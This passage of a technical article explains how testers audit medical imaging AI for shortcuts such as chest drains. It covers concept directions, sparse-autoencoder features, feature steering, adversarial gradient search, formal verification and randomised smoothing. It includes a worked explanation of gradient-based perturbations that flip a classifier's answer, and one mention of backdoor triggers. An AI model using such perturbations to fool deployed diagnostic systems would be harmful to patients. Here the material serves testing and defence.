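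*The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* reaches a less reassuring conclusion, that encoding attributes leads to fairness gaps. It studied whole networks trained to detect each disease, which gives training more opportunity to build race into the calculation. Kim and colleagues added a simple final step to unchanged networks, and they say that most systems in use have had further training, so their result may not carry over. Shortcut testing, described in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, measures whether stronger encoding of an attribute goes with larger differences between patient groups. A strong correlation would make it more likely that a model relies on the attribute, but it wouldn't show the effect of changing the attribute in a single model.

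### Directions for concepts

If a tester can say how the activations change when a drain appears, there is no need to retrain anything. That change is called a concept direction, v. The tester can then calculate how much the pneumothorax total z responds to a small move in that direction:

S = ∇z · v

where ∇z is the list of gradients of z with respect to the activations. In the example with two activations, a drain raises h₁ and lowers h₂ by the same amount, so v = (1, −1). Network A has gradients (1, 1), which gives S = 0. Network B has gradients (2, 0), which gives S = 2. The calculation separates the two networks that the probe could not. Testers often report the share of images for which S is positive. A test of this kind for named concepts is what made some participants in Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues' study more willing to reject the faulty dog classifier.

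The result depends on the direction used, and the obvious choice, the probe's weights, can be wrong. Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, warn that distractors in the data also affect a probe's weights. Suppose that in another network h₁ rises with both drains and image brightness, while h₂ rises only with brightness. The best probe for drains is h₁ − h₂, with weights (1, −1), because the subtraction cancels the brightness. But adding a drain moves the activations by (1, 0), so that is the correct direction. If the network's total is h₂, the network ignores drains, and the correct direction gives S = 0. The probe's direction gives S = −1, which wrongly suggests that the network uses them.

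A common alternative is to average the model's activations for X-rays with drains and subtract the average for those without. This avoids the problem as long as the two groups are otherwise alike. If patients with drains are mostly in intensive care, where staff use portable X-ray machines, the difference will also reflect how portable X-rays look.

Directions can also help clean data. Pahde and colleagues score every image by v·h and have people confirm or correct the labels of the highest-scoring images. The researchers then recalculate the direction with the better labels and repeat the process. With a few examples of a pacemaker or a plaster on the skin, a team can find many more without looking through the whole collection.

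### Sparse autoencoders

Finding a concept direction requires labelled examples, so this method can't reveal a shortcut that nobody has thought of. Sparse autoencoders are trained without labels. Networks seem to represent more concepts than they have activations, so a single activation may respond to several unrelated things, which sparse autoencoders are meant to separate.

The autoencoder is a second, smaller network that learns to rebuild the first network's activations from a long list of features:

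ĥ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_M d_M

Each dᵢ is a fixed direction of length 1, and fᵢ is the strength of that feature for the input at hand, which is zero or positive. M is usually several times the number of activations. Training adjusts the directions, and the formula that calculates the strengths from h, to make this loss small:

L = |h − ĥ|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + f_M)

The first term penalises reconstruction errors, and the second penalises having many strong features. Suppose h = (3, 4). The autoencoder could rebuild it exactly with two features, one of strength 3 along (1, 0) and one of strength 4 along (0, 1), for a penalty of 7λ. It could also use a single feature of strength 5 along (0.6, 0.8), for a penalty of 5λ. If that combination comes up often, training will favour the single feature. Researchers hope that combinations which recur across thousands of X-rays correspond to things such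 as drains or enlarged hearts.

The penalty makes every feature slightly too weak and removes faint signals entirely. If a signal of strength a has a direction to itself, the loss for that direction is (a − f)² + λf, which is smallest at f = a − λ/2, or at f = 0 if a is below λ/2. Newer versions avoid this shrinkage by penalizing the number of active features or keeping only the strongest ones, but they still leave out some information.

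### How features get their names

The autoencoder produces thousands of features, identified only by number. Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues (2025) named such features automatically in *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders*. They studied MAIRA-2, a Microsoft model that drafts the findings section of chest X-ray reports, and trained an autoencoder with 16,384 features on activations from the middle of the model. For each feature, they gave a general language model 50 examples, some that strongly activated the feature and some that didn't activate it, and asked for a short description. Then they gave a language model the description and 200 new examples and asked it to predict which would activate the feature.

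They scored the predictions with F1, which combines the share of predicted activations that were correct with the share of activating examples that were identified. A perfect score is 1, and guessing gives about 0.5. Only 288 features (1.8%) scored above 0.75, and 7,500 (46%) scored below 0.5. A feature described as findings about placing or removing a chest tube scored 0.96.

This yield is low, but it doesn't show that nearly half of the features are meaningless. The team gave the naming model only text because they doubted it could read X-rays reliably. A feature that responds to something visible but rarely mentioned in reports would be hard to name this way.

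Results were better for two general imaging networks, DINOv3 and BiomedParse. Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, trained autoencoders on the networks' activations from 909,873 CT and MRI images. The best autoencoder reproduced 94.1% of the variation in the activations. MedGemma, a model that can read images, then described the 100 clearest features of each network. When MedGemma had to pick the right description from five, it chose correctly for 83 DINOv3 features and 70 BiomedParse features. Guessing would be right for about 20 of each network's 100 features.

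However, the same model wrote and judged the descriptions, and no doctor checked them. The images showed only normal anatomy, so the features cover things like body region and scan type, not disease.

As a control, Wesp and colleagues applied autoencoders to a network with random weights. The autoencoders reproduced up to 91.5% of the variation in its activations, although the network had learned nothing. Classifiers trained on the resulting features had AUCs of only 0.61 to 0.65 for recognising anatomy, compared with about 0.91 for the original activations of the trained networks. Good reconstruction is therefore not evidence that the features are meaningful.

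Ten features kept 87.8% of BiomedParse's AUC, or about 0.80. Because guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, they kept about three quarters of the network's performance above chance.

An accurate description of a feature can also combine two things that a tester needs to separate. Renzulli, Lepoutre and colleagues (2025), in *MedSAE*, applied an autoencoder to MedCLIP, the X-ray network that Pedersen and colleagues had probed for pneumothorax. They found 21 distinct descriptions that predicted activation with at least 70% accuracy. One was "Severe right-sided pneumothorax with significant subcutaneous emphysema and multiple lines/tubes in place". Subcutaneous emphysema is air under the skin. This feature evidently combines the disease with its treatment, so a pneumothorax classifier that relied on it might be using either.

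### Turning a feature up

Naming features is still only reading. To test reliance, the tester changes a feature while the model is running and compares the outputs. To switch feature i off, the tester subtracts its contribution, fᵢdᵢ, from the activations. To turn it up, the tester adds a multiple of its direction:

h′ = h + αdᵢ

The remaining layers then run as usual on h′. This is like editing the drain out of an X-ray, except that the edit happens inside the network and doesn't have to look realistic.

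Bouzid and colleagues turned up accurately named features in MAIRA-2 for 7,906 patient studies and had a language model compare the reports before and after. Ideally, turning up a feature for pleural effusion would add an effusion to the report and change nothing else. For the most successful feature, just 11.3% of reports changed only as intended. Across all features, nothing changed in about 35% of cases. Other changes were clearly unwanted. One feature, with an F1 of 0.86, was named for passages saying that the radiologist had telephoned the result to a colleague. In one case, turning it up added a collapsed lung to the report.

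Some of these failures may be due to how the effects were measured. If a report already mentions an effusion, turning up that feature adds nothing. The team also applied the same change at every word and image position, which is crude. But a feature that predicts telephone calls in text and adds a pneumothorax to the report when turned up isn't a reliable way to control mentions of telephone calls. The feature's name describes when it is active, which can differ from its effect on the output.

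### Why a reworded question gets a different answer

*PSF-Med* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026), the most complete attempt so far to trace a clinical model's fault to an internal feature, began with black-box testing. It paired 26,850 questions about chest X-rays from the US, Spain and Vietnam with 92,856 rewordings. A language model checked that each rewording would have the same answer as the original question for every possible X-ray, and a second model agreed with it on 458 of 500 pairs. Rewording a question flipped the answer between yes and no in 3% to 37% of cases, depending on the model tested.

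MedGemma 27B changed its answer on only 9.4% of questions about whether a finding was present, but it also kept the same answer on 85% of those questions when the team replaced the X-ray with a blank image. Some of its consistency probably came from making little use of the X-ray, so a low rate of changed answers wasn't necessarily a good sign.

The team chose the smaller MedGemma 4B to study what happens inside the model. On the US images, at least one rewording flipped the model's answer for 15.6% of questions. In one case, it answered yes to "Does this X-ray show a pneumothorax?" and no when asked about radiographic evidence of a collapsed lung. The team selected 158 clear flips and used a sparse autoencoder at layer 17 of 34 to look for features whose strength differed between the two wordings.

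Feature 3818 seems to respond to formal language. Its strength was 302 to 386 when the question asked whether there was "evidence of" a finding, and 0 to 50 when it asked "Can you see" one. The word "evidence" wasn't the cause, since a casual question containing it gave a strength of 68. "Is cardiomegaly present?" gave 312, while "Big heart?" gave 23. The model tended to answer "no" more often when the feature was active.

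The team tested this by undoing the change in that one feature. They took the activations for the reworded question and subtracted the difference in strength:

h_patched = h_reworded − (f_reworded − f_original) d

They measured the effect on the margin, which is the model's score for "yes" minus its score for "no". On average, the patch recovered 44.8% of the change in margin, but it reversed only 23 of the 158 flips. Partly recovering the margin can leave the answer unchanged. For example, if the margin falls from +1 to −2 after rewording, recovering 44.8% of the change brings it back to about −0.7, and the answer is still "no".

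The researchers also set the feature to zero for all questions, which gives a better idea of its importance. For comparison, they rewrote each question in a standard form, "Is [finding] present in this chest radiograph?", which anyone could do without access to the model's internals.

| Change | Questions with a flip | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.6% | 78.2% |
| Feature 3818 set to zero | 10.8% | 76.9% |
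| Question rewritten | 12.4% | 77.6% |
| Both | 9.2% | 76.1% |
| Unrelated feature set to zero | 15.4% | 78.1% |

The control in the last row shows that interfering with just any feature of similar strength doesn't reduce the flips. The team identified feature 3818 from flips on the US images, but setting it to zero also reduced the flip rate on Spanish images, from 42.4% to 33.8%.

This is good evidence that the model relies on the tone of a question and that feature 3818 accounts for some of the effect. It doesn't account for all of it, since most flips remained after the patch and some other features had effects nearly as large. Rewriting the questions, which requires no access to the model's internals, achieved two thirds of the reduction that switching off the feature did.

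The fix could also produce more false alarms, because it holds this feature at zero and the model was more likely to answer yes when the feature was weak. Sadanandan and Behzadan acknowledge that they didn't measure this effect.

### Finding the chest drain without drain labels

In November 2026, Fel, Kowal and colleagues at the company Goodfire applied these methods to the chest drain in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*. They built a training set of 1,152 X-rays from CheXpert in which drain and disease always coincided, with half showing a pneumothorax and a drain and half showing neither. They put a simple classifier on top of RAD-DINO, an existing X-ray network that they left unchanged.

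The test used 100 patients, 25 for each combination of disease and drain. The classifier's accuracy in its worst-performing group was 33.3%. When the same classifier was trained on data balanced across the four groups, its worst-group accuracy was 56.0%.

The team then tried to correct the classifier without using information about which X-rays had drains at any step. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 12,288 features on RAD-DINO's activations and kept the 120 features that best separated X-rays with pneumothorax from those without. A language model, Claude Opus 5.5, described each of these features and scored how likely it was to be a shortcut, from 0 to 10. Of the 120, 38 scored at least 8. The descriptions included a drain crossing the chest, heart monitor leads, text printed on the image and the black strip at its border. In a separate run, the team asked only about tubes, drains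 and lines, and 24 features scored at least 8.

The next step turned the features into directions. The team used the selected features to score 600 other X-rays and compared the highest-scoring 40% with the lowest-scoring 40%, separately for patients with and without the disease. From the differences they calculated up to eight directions, since a drain can lie on either side of the chest and at different angles. They then trained the classifier again with an extra penalty for responding to those directions. In its simplest form, with one direction v, the penalty is

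λ(∇z · v)²

which is the square of the sensitivity S from earlier, multiplied by a constant. In the example with two activations, Network B would incur this penalty and Network A would not. The drain remains encoded in RAD-DINO's activations, and the penalty acts only on whether the classifier relies on it.

After this correction, accuracy in the worst group was as high as with balanced training, and higher with several versions of the penalty. Fel and colleagues suggest that the features may have captured misleading cues besides the drain.

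This result is useful to testers because a list of internal features pointed to the shortcut when the training data could not. But the experiment still relied on drain labels. The team used them to balance the 600 X-rays and to choose the method's settings, which were selected for accuracy on a validation set divided by drain and disease. A hospital without drain labels could not do either. The instructions for the broader search also mentioned medical equipment, which was a strong hint about the shortcut.

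The test was also small. With 25 patients in a group, an accuracy of 56% has a 95% interval of roughly 37% to 73%, so the difference described as "exceeded" may be due to chance. A classifier with 56% accuracy in its worst group is still wrong about almost half of those patients. The experiment shows that features can help remove a known type of shortcut, but it doesn't show that the resulting classifier would be fit for use.

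### What a list of features can miss

A model may still use drains even if a tester finds no drain feature among those a current autoencoder extracts. An autoencoder that reproduces 94% of the variation in the activations leaves 6% unexplained, and information about drains could be in that 6%.

*Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) gives an example from outside medicine. The language model Claude 3 Sonnet could name all the London boroughs, but an autoencoder with 34 million features had features for only about 60% of them. O'Neill and colleagues found that autoencoders trained only on medical text explained 15% to 20% more of the variation than those trained on general text. This is a reason for caution about PSF-Med, which used an autoencoder made for the general model that MedGemma is based on.

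A concept can also be spread across several features. One drain feature may split into several, such as one for drains on the left and another for drains on the right, or a more specific feature may activate in some images instead of the general one. If switching off a single feature changes nothing, that is weak evidence that the model doesn't use information about drains, because other features may still carry it.

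O'Neill and colleagues cite work showing that autoencoders trained on the same model and data, but with different random starting values, learn substantially different features. Two auditors could therefore examine the same product and produce different lists of features. They would have a firmer basis for agreement if they compared how changing the features affects the model's output, and repeated the work with several autoencoders.

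Someone also has to decide which features are medically acceptable, which can't be determined from the activations alone. Air under the skin may come from the injury that caused the lung to collapse, which makes it useful evidence, or from inserting a chest tube. Whether the tube is a shortcut depends on the model's task. A feature for chest tubes is a fault in a model meant to find untreated pneumothoraces, but MAIRA-2 needs one because a radiology report should mention the tube.

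## What can be proved from a model's weights?

Testers can use a model's weights without interpreting them. The easiest method is to count the neurons that a set of tests activates, but this shows the least. A mathematical proof can cover every input in a defined set, even if the set is far too large to test exhaustively, but current tools can produce such proofs only for small networks or small changes to the input.

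### Counting active neurons

Programmers judge a set of tests partly by its coverage, the share of the program's statements that the tests execute. *DeepXplore* (2017) introduced a version for neural networks. If N is the set of neurons, T is the set of test inputs and out(n, x) is the activation of neuron n for input x, then

neuron coverage = |{n in N : out(n, x) > t for some x in T}| / |N|

where t is a threshold the tester chooses.

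ITU's test specification takes its figure of 34% from this paper, where it is an upper limit for very small test sets. The researchers ran ten random inputs through each of 15 networks. In every network, the inputs executed all of the code, but they activated only 0.3% to 33.1% of the neurons at a threshold of 0.75. Larger test sets activate more neurons. A full set of 10,000 handwritten digits activated 58% to 84% in the three networks that read digits.

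Coverage rises with the variety of the inputs. In one of the digit networks, two images of the same digit activated about 84 neurons each and had 74 in common on average, while images of different digits had 46 in common. But later experiments mostly suggest that higher coverage doesn't mean finding more faults. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) found a weak negative correlation (−0.16 to −0.29) between neuron coverage and one measure of robustness. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) built 200 test sets of 1,000 images and compared a newer coverage measure with the share of images altered to fool the network. The correlation was −0.54, so sets with more of these images tended to have lower coverage. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity*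 (2021) rarely found significant correlations between coverage and the number of faults.

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, confirmed that generating tests to raise neuron coverage is less effective than using gradients to search for failures. However, retraining a network with the gradient-based method did not fix the defects that the coverage-driven tests had found, so coverage-driven tests may still find different kinds of faults. This evidence comes mainly from images of digits and everyday photographs, and might not apply exactly to X-rays. ISO/IEC (2020) lists neuron coverage and several variants among the white-box measures for neural networks.

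Coverage would not have exposed the chest drain problem. If a network has a neuron that responds to drains, a test set full of treated patients will activate it. The neuron then counts as covered, and the network gets those images right.

### Searching for failures

During training, gradients show how to change the weights to reduce the loss. A tester can instead keep the weights fixed and use the gradient for each pixel to increase the loss. The simplest version takes one step:

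x′ = x + ε · sign(∂L/∂x)

One attack uses the model's gradient to make every pixel brighter or darker by ε, whichever makes the model's answer worse. Other versions take many smaller steps and recalculate the gradient after each.

Suppose a pneumothorax model gives a 224-by-224 X-ray a total z of 2, which is a score of 0.88. Changing any one pixel by one brightness level changes z by only 0.0001. If the tester changes all 50,176 pixels by one level, each in the direction that lowers z, then z falls by about 5 to −3 and the score drops to 0.05, although nobody could see the difference in the image. If the directions are random, most of the changes cancel out, and the typical effect on z is √50,176 × 0.0001, or about 0.02. Real gradients change as the pixels change, so the effect would not be exactly this large, but this is why a model can look stable under random noise and still fail under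 a tiny, carefully chosen change. Without the weights, the tester would need an extra run per pixel to estimate the directions.

DeepXplore uses gradients to look for inputs on which several networks disagree. Starting from an image that all of them assign to class c, it changes the pixels to increase

Σ_{k≠j} F_k(x)[c] − λ₁ F_j(x)[c] + λ₂ f_n(x)

F_k(x)[c] is the probability that network k gives to class c, and j is the network that the search is meant to make fail. The last term rewards activating a neuron n that has been inactive so far, and λ₁ and λ₂ balance the terms. The new images need no labels, because when the networks disagree, at least one is wrong. On average, the software found an error within a second on a laptop. One driving network steered correctly on a road image but into the guardrail on a slightly darker copy. Disagreement might not reveal reliance on the chest drain,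 though, since networks trained on the same X-rays may all have learned to use it.

In *CalCErt*, Fillioux, Christodoulidis and colleagues (2026) indirectly compared random and gradient-guided changes to medical images. They calculated limits on how far a model's confidence could depart from its accuracy after a small change to the image, then tried to break those limits. For their smallest network, random noise broke about 1% of the limits on eight collections of images. Gradient-guided changes of the same maximum size broke 2% to 9%, depending on the method.

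Some failures are so common that gradients are unnecessary. Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification*, argue that worst cases may be less representative of medical practice than ordinary faults such as a blurred image. They measure the probability that a model gives the right answer after a random change δ:

R(x) = P(f(x + δ) = y)

where y is the correct label. This requires only queries. A network that classified 91% of unaltered bowel tissue images correctly had a robustness of 77% when the colour saturation varied, 66% when the image was out of focus and just 40% with motion blur. A larger network did hardly better with motion blur, at 41%. A hospital would learn more from this test than from a gradient search if its main worry is a moving patient or a faulty scanner. The gradient search is better for finding rare failures that a random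 sample would probably miss, including those an attacker might exploit.

Neither search can show that a model has no failures. The journal version of *DeepXplore* acknowledges this as a key limitation of its method.

### Proof by interval

Formal verification replaces the search with a mathematical argument about every input in a set. Let x be an image that the model classifies correctly as y, and let S(x) be a set of altered versions of it. The usual property is

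for every x′ in S(x), argmax f(x′) = y

where argmax picks the class with the highest score. In other words, the predicted class stays the same throughout S(x). A verification tool can return a proof, a counterexample (an image in S(x) that the model puts in another class) or "unknown".

The simplest kind of proof tracks the range of each number in the network. Take a tiny network with two inputs and the score

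s = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − 2 · ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

Between layers, the imaging networks apply ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero. Suppose a positive score means pneumothorax. For the input (0.7, 0.2), the score is 0.5 − 0 = 0.5. The tester wants to know whether the score stays positive when both inputs vary.

If x₁ and x₂ can each move by up to 0.1, then x₁ lies in [0.6, 0.8] and x₂ in [0.1, 0.3]. The difference x₁ − x₂ is at least 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3, and x₁ + x₂ − 1 is at most 0.8 + 0.3 − 1 = 0.1. The score is therefore at least 0.3 − 2 × 0.1 = 0.1. This short calculation proves that the score is positive for all of the infinitely many inputs in these ranges.

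| Range of x₁ | Range of x₂ | Lower bound on s | True minimum of s | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.1 to 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | Proof |
| 0.55 to 0.85 | 0.05 to 0.35 | −0.2 | 0.1 | Unknown |
| 0.5 to 0.9 | 0 to 0.4 | −0.5 | −0.1 | Counterexample at (0.9, 0.4) |

In the second row, the score is always positive, but the bound is too loose to prove it. The bound combines the smallest possible first term, which requires x₁ = 0.55, with the largest possible second term, which requires x₁ = 0.85, and no single input has both values. In the third row, the bound alone is also inconclusive, but the input (0.9, 0.4) gives 0.5 − 2 × 0.3 = −0.1, so the property is false.

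A tool can often settle a case like the second by splitting the range and calculating a bound for each piece. With x₁ between 0.55 and 0.7, the lower bound is 0.2 − 2 × 0.05 = 0.1. The other half has a lower bound of −0.05, so the tool splits it again at 0.775. The two new pieces have lower bounds of 0.1 and 0.025. All the lower bounds are now positive, which completes the proof. This technique is called branch and bound, and the leading tools combine it with methods that calculate tighter bounds.

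### Proofs for small medical images

In *Verification of Medical Image Classifiers under Clinically Aligned Perturbations*, DiSanto and Aghdam tried this on chest X-rays labelled for pneumonia and photographs of skin lesions, all reduced to 28 by 28 pixels. They trained two small networks on each collection. The networks reached about 83% accuracy on the X-rays and 69% to 71% on the skin images. For each test setting, they chose 20 images that the network classified correctly.

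They defined S(x) in two ways. With pixel noise, every pixel can change independently by up to ε. With a brightness shift, every pixel changes by the same amount β, as might happen when the exposure varies:

x′ = clip(x + β, 0, 1), with β between −b and b

where "clip" keeps each pixel within the valid range. Each question went to two tools, Marabou and α,β-CROWN. The 640 runs gave 416 proofs, 145 counterexamples and 79 unknowns, according to the paper's text. Its chart comparing the tools adds up to 406, 160 and 74 instead, a discrepancy that doesn't affect the overall picture. The tools never contradicted each other. Marabou left 71 questions open, and α,β-CROWN settled 68 of them, 62 with a counterexample.

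Brightness shifts exposed more failures than pixel noise. For the convolutional network on X-rays, they produced 23 counterexamples, compared with one for noise. DiSanto and Aghdam conclude that brightness shifts reveal more severe failures, but the shifts they tested on the X-rays were larger than the noise. Brightness could shift by up to 5 or 10 levels out of 255, while noise was limited to 1 or 3. With equal limits, noise would include every brightness shift, because pixels that can change independently can also all change by the same amount. Any failure under a brightness shift would then also be a failure under noise. The experiment still shows that changing the exposure by at most 4% of the brightness range can alter these networks' answers.

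A tester could check how a model handles brightness changes almost as well without the weights. If an X-ray has 256 whole-number brightness levels, shifting the whole image by −10 to +10 levels produces only 21 images, and anyone who can run the model can test them all. Changing each of 784 pixels independently within the same range produces up to 21^784 images, a number with more than 1,000 digits, so certainty about all of them requires a proof.

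The images were also much smaller than those a hospital model would normally use. Each pixel of a 28-by-28 image covers an 8-by-8 block of a 224-by-224 X-ray. A rim of air 5 pixels wide on the larger X-ray, enough to show a pneumothorax, would be narrower than one pixel on the smaller one. DiSanto and Aghdam chose small models to make verification feasible, and say that this limits how directly the results apply to modern networks.

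### Why large networks are hard

An exact method considers the two states of each ReLU separately. In the second row of the table, x₁ − x₂ is always positive, so the first ReLU is always on. The second can be on or off, which makes it unstable. When it is off, the score is x₁ − x₂, which is at least 0.2. When it is on, the score is 2 − x₁ − 3x₂, which is at least 0.1. The exact minimum is therefore 0.1.

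A network with k unstable units has up to 2^k cases. Fifty unstable units allow more than a quadrillion, and an imaging network can have many thousands of units. Larger networks and larger changes to the image tend to produce more unstable units. Tools can rule out many cases at once, but no known method avoids this exponential growth in cases for every network.

Looser calculations are faster, and can sometimes prove more in the time available. *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) compared methods on 40 properties of small networks for preventing aircraft collisions, which have only five inputs. Simple interval bounds proved none of them. An exact method proved 17 but reached the 15-minute time limit on another 17. An approximate method that tracks how the numbers depend on one another proved 19, and took less than a second per property on average.

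*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes what tool builders now attempt. The competition listed 13 tools and had 30 benchmarks, none of which used medical images. α,β-CROWN came first, followed by Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

The largest network in the competition, VGG-16, has 138 million weights, but the number of weights is a poor guide to how hard verification is. Some of the 18 questions about VGG-16 allow a change to only one pixel, while others allow changes to all 150,528 input values. The benchmark's designers shrank the usual vision transformer design to about 70,000 weights to make verification feasible. These small versions classified about 60% of ordinary photographs correctly. MedGemma 4B, the medical model whose answers changed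 when testers reworded a question, has about four billion weights. NNV3 can't yet handle attention layers, a central component of transformers and language models.

One entrant, SobolBox, used only queries and finished twelfth. It can find genuine counterexamples, but its positive verdicts come from sampled outputs, so they are not proofs. It can't accept more than 21,201 input values, less than half the number of pixels in a 224-by-224 X-ray.

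### A certificate from queries alone

Randomised smoothing gives a statistical guarantee for a whole set of inputs without using the weights. The tester adds random noise to an X-ray many times, runs the model f on each noisy copy and takes the most common answer. This procedure is a new classifier, g. If nearly all copies get the same answer, a small change to the original X-ray cannot overturn the majority, because noisy copies of two very similar images are hard to tell apart. For normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ, the majority answer stays the same for any change smaller than

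R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Here p, which must be above 0.5, is a lower bound on the probability that a noisy copy gets the majority answer. Φ⁻¹ converts p into a number of standard deviations. R limits the overall size of the change, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes.

Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 1, σ is 0.25, and the model answers "pneumothorax" for all 1,000 noisy copies. The confidence calculation for tests without a failure gives p ≥ 0.997 with 95% confidence. Then Φ⁻¹(p) is about 2.75, and R is about 0.69. A single pixel could change by more than two thirds of the full range without altering the majority answer. But shifting every pixel of a 224-by-224 X-ray by β has size 224β, so the certificate covers a uniform brightness shift of only about 0.8 on a 0-to-255 scale.

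Randomised smoothing uses black-box queries to support a claim about infinitely many inputs, which usually requires white-box testing. The claim has up to a 5% chance of being wrong here, and it applies to the smoothed model g, not to the original model f. To benefit from it, a hospital would have to run the model 1,000 times for each patient. Fillioux and colleagues note that the method requires retraining the model or tuning it to the noise, so an outside tester may need the developer's help.

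Tumlin and colleagues have used a weaker guarantee, based on sampling, for networks that outline structures in lung X-rays. Their software runs the network on random inputs from a chosen distribution and calculates a range for the outputs. With 9,230 samples, users can be 99.9% confident that at least 99.9% of new inputs from the same distribution will give outputs within that range. This is closer to the confidence bounds for ordinary tests than to a proof, because the remaining 0.1% may include a dangerous input.

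### Certifying confidence

A model can keep giving the same answer while its stated probability becomes misleading. Fillioux and colleagues therefore tried to certify calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. They sorted predictions into bins by confidence and calculated a limit for each bin:

gap after the change ≤ gap now + sampling allowance + L × R

R is the largest change allowed to the image, and L is the fastest rate at which confidence can change. For example, if 200 predictions have an average confidence of 0.86 and 82% are correct, the gap is 0.04. The sampling allowance is about 0.10. If L is 0.3 and R is 0.1, the last term, L × R, adds 0.03, which gives a limit of about 0.17.

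Calculating L requires access to gradients but no retraining. The limits held in 90% to 99% of bins across the eight collections whose test images resembled those used to set the limits. They held much less often on three collections where the images differed. For one type of network, they held in only 23% of bins under two of the attacks.

These limits are estimates, not strict proofs, because the method calculates L from the gradients at the original images, and gradients can be steeper nearby. The two-input network shows how the method can fail. At (0.7, 0.2), the score rises at a rate of 1 with x₁ and falls at a rate of 1 with x₂, so the gradient has length √2, or about 1.41. By this method, moving 0.28 to the point (0.9, 0.4) could lower the score by at most 0.4, from 0.5 to 0.1, so it would stay positive. The true score there is −0.1, because the second ReLU switches on between the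 two points and the gradient's length rises to 3.16.

The sampling allowance accounts for chance in choosing the 200 predictions, but not for correct answers that a harmful change to the images could turn into wrong ones. Fillioux and colleagues describe their work as an exploratory first step and acknowledge that the gradient is an approximation.

### When certificates vary or fail

A proof applies to one particular set of weights. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten networks to read handwritten digits, changing only the random seed. The networks' accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.057 percentage points. The researchers gave the verifier α,β-CROWN up to five minutes to prove that each network's answer would not change under a certain level of noise, for 100 images per network. It succeeded on an average of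 54% of images, with a standard deviation of 29 points across networks. On photographs of the surface of Mars, the standard deviation reached 12 points.

Some of this variation may reflect how easy each network is to verify, since the tool can run out of time before proving that a robust network is robust. A retrained model needs a new certificate, just as it needs new stress tests. Choosing the seed with the best result may not help much, because a network that does well on some images may not do well on others. Across networks, the correlation between results on one half of the images and results on the other half was at least 0.97 for the digits, but as low as 0.31 for the Mars photographs.

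The software that issues certificates can also be wrong. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, found several faults in an existing certifier. They took an ordinary digit network and repeatedly halved the weights in one layer while doubling those in the next. This hardly affects the network's behaviour, because the two changes cancel out. But the certifier calculated that the outputs could change only very slowly, and it certified 98% of 10,000 test images as both correctly classified and robust. The team found counterexamples for 8,682 of these certified images.

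Tobler and colleagues then wrote a certifier in Dafny, a programming language that lets a computer check proofs about the code. The certifier calculates with exact fractions to avoid rounding errors, but the network still rounds its numbers when it runs, so a proof may not match the deployed software exactly. A counterexample very close to the boundary between two classes can pass or fail depending on which software runs the network. Ladner and colleagues tightened the competition's rules in 2026 because of this problem.

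### A shortcut can pass

Even a flawless proof covers only the property specified. Suppose a model diagnoses pneumothorax whenever it detects a chest drain. Altering each pixel by two brightness levels would not hide the drain, so a proof could correctly show that the diagnosis stays the same under such changes for every treated patient in the test set. The model could still consistently miss the disease in untreated patients. Tests such as DiSanto and Aghdam's would not reveal this, because they start from only the images that the model classifies correctly.

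A certificate for small changes doesn't cover adding or removing a drain either. If a drain changes 1,000 pixels by 0.3 each, the overall size of the change is √1,000 × 0.3, or about 9.5, which is far above the limit of 0.69 in the smoothing example. The certificate also doesn't cover a backdoor whose trigger lies outside the set of changes it was proved for.

A tester could try to prove a property about the drain, for example that the score moves by no more than 0.05 whatever values the pixels under the drain take, if the rest of the X-ray stays fixed. A proof would show that the model doesn't rely on those pixels in that X-ray. But the possible values would include countless meaningless patterns as well as realistic images, so a counterexample might have nothing to do with drains. For a large network, the bounds on the score would probably also be too loose to settle the question.

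An image generator can also define the set. One of the competition's benchmarks joins a generator to the network under test, so that five numbers control a road scene and the tool only has to consider ranges of those numbers. A similar generator could vary the position and brightness of a drain. The proof would cover the drains that the generator can draw, which may differ from those in real patients.

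The property is much easier to write when the suspected shortcut has its own input field, as it might in a risk score calculated from patient records. Tumlin and colleagues tested two networks that classify people in census data. With all other inputs fixed, they proved that changing a sensitive attribute could not alter the prediction for 87% of the people tested on one network and 89% on the other. A tester could check this just as well by running each person's record with every value of the attribute. Proof becomes useful when the other inputs can vary too, but it also becomes harder. At the largest variation tested, the share of people with a proof fell to 22% for one network and 27% for the other. Even a complete proof that a clinical score does not depend on its "chest drain" field would not rule out the model using a related field, such as a billing code for inserting the drain.

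## Are models built to be readable easier to verify?

It is hard to prove how far one input can change a neural network's score, because the network combines every input with all the others. An additive model scores most inputs separately, which makes the proof easy. Additive models are mainly used for patient records, where each input is a named variable such as age or temperature.

### A sum of curves

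An additive model has one curve for each variable. It reads a value from each curve and adds the values up. The version in Caruana, Lou and colleagues' *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015) also has a few terms for pairs of variables:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here p is the predicted probability, β₀ is a baseline, fⱼ is the curve for variable j, and fᵢⱼ is a grid of values for the pair of variables i and j. The left side is the log odds. Logistic regression, a much older method, is the special case in which every curve is a straight line and there are no pair terms.

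The table shows how such a model might score the risk of death for an imaginary pneumonia patient. The values for age and fever are close to those in Caruana and colleagues' model.

| Term | Patient's value | Contribution to log odds |
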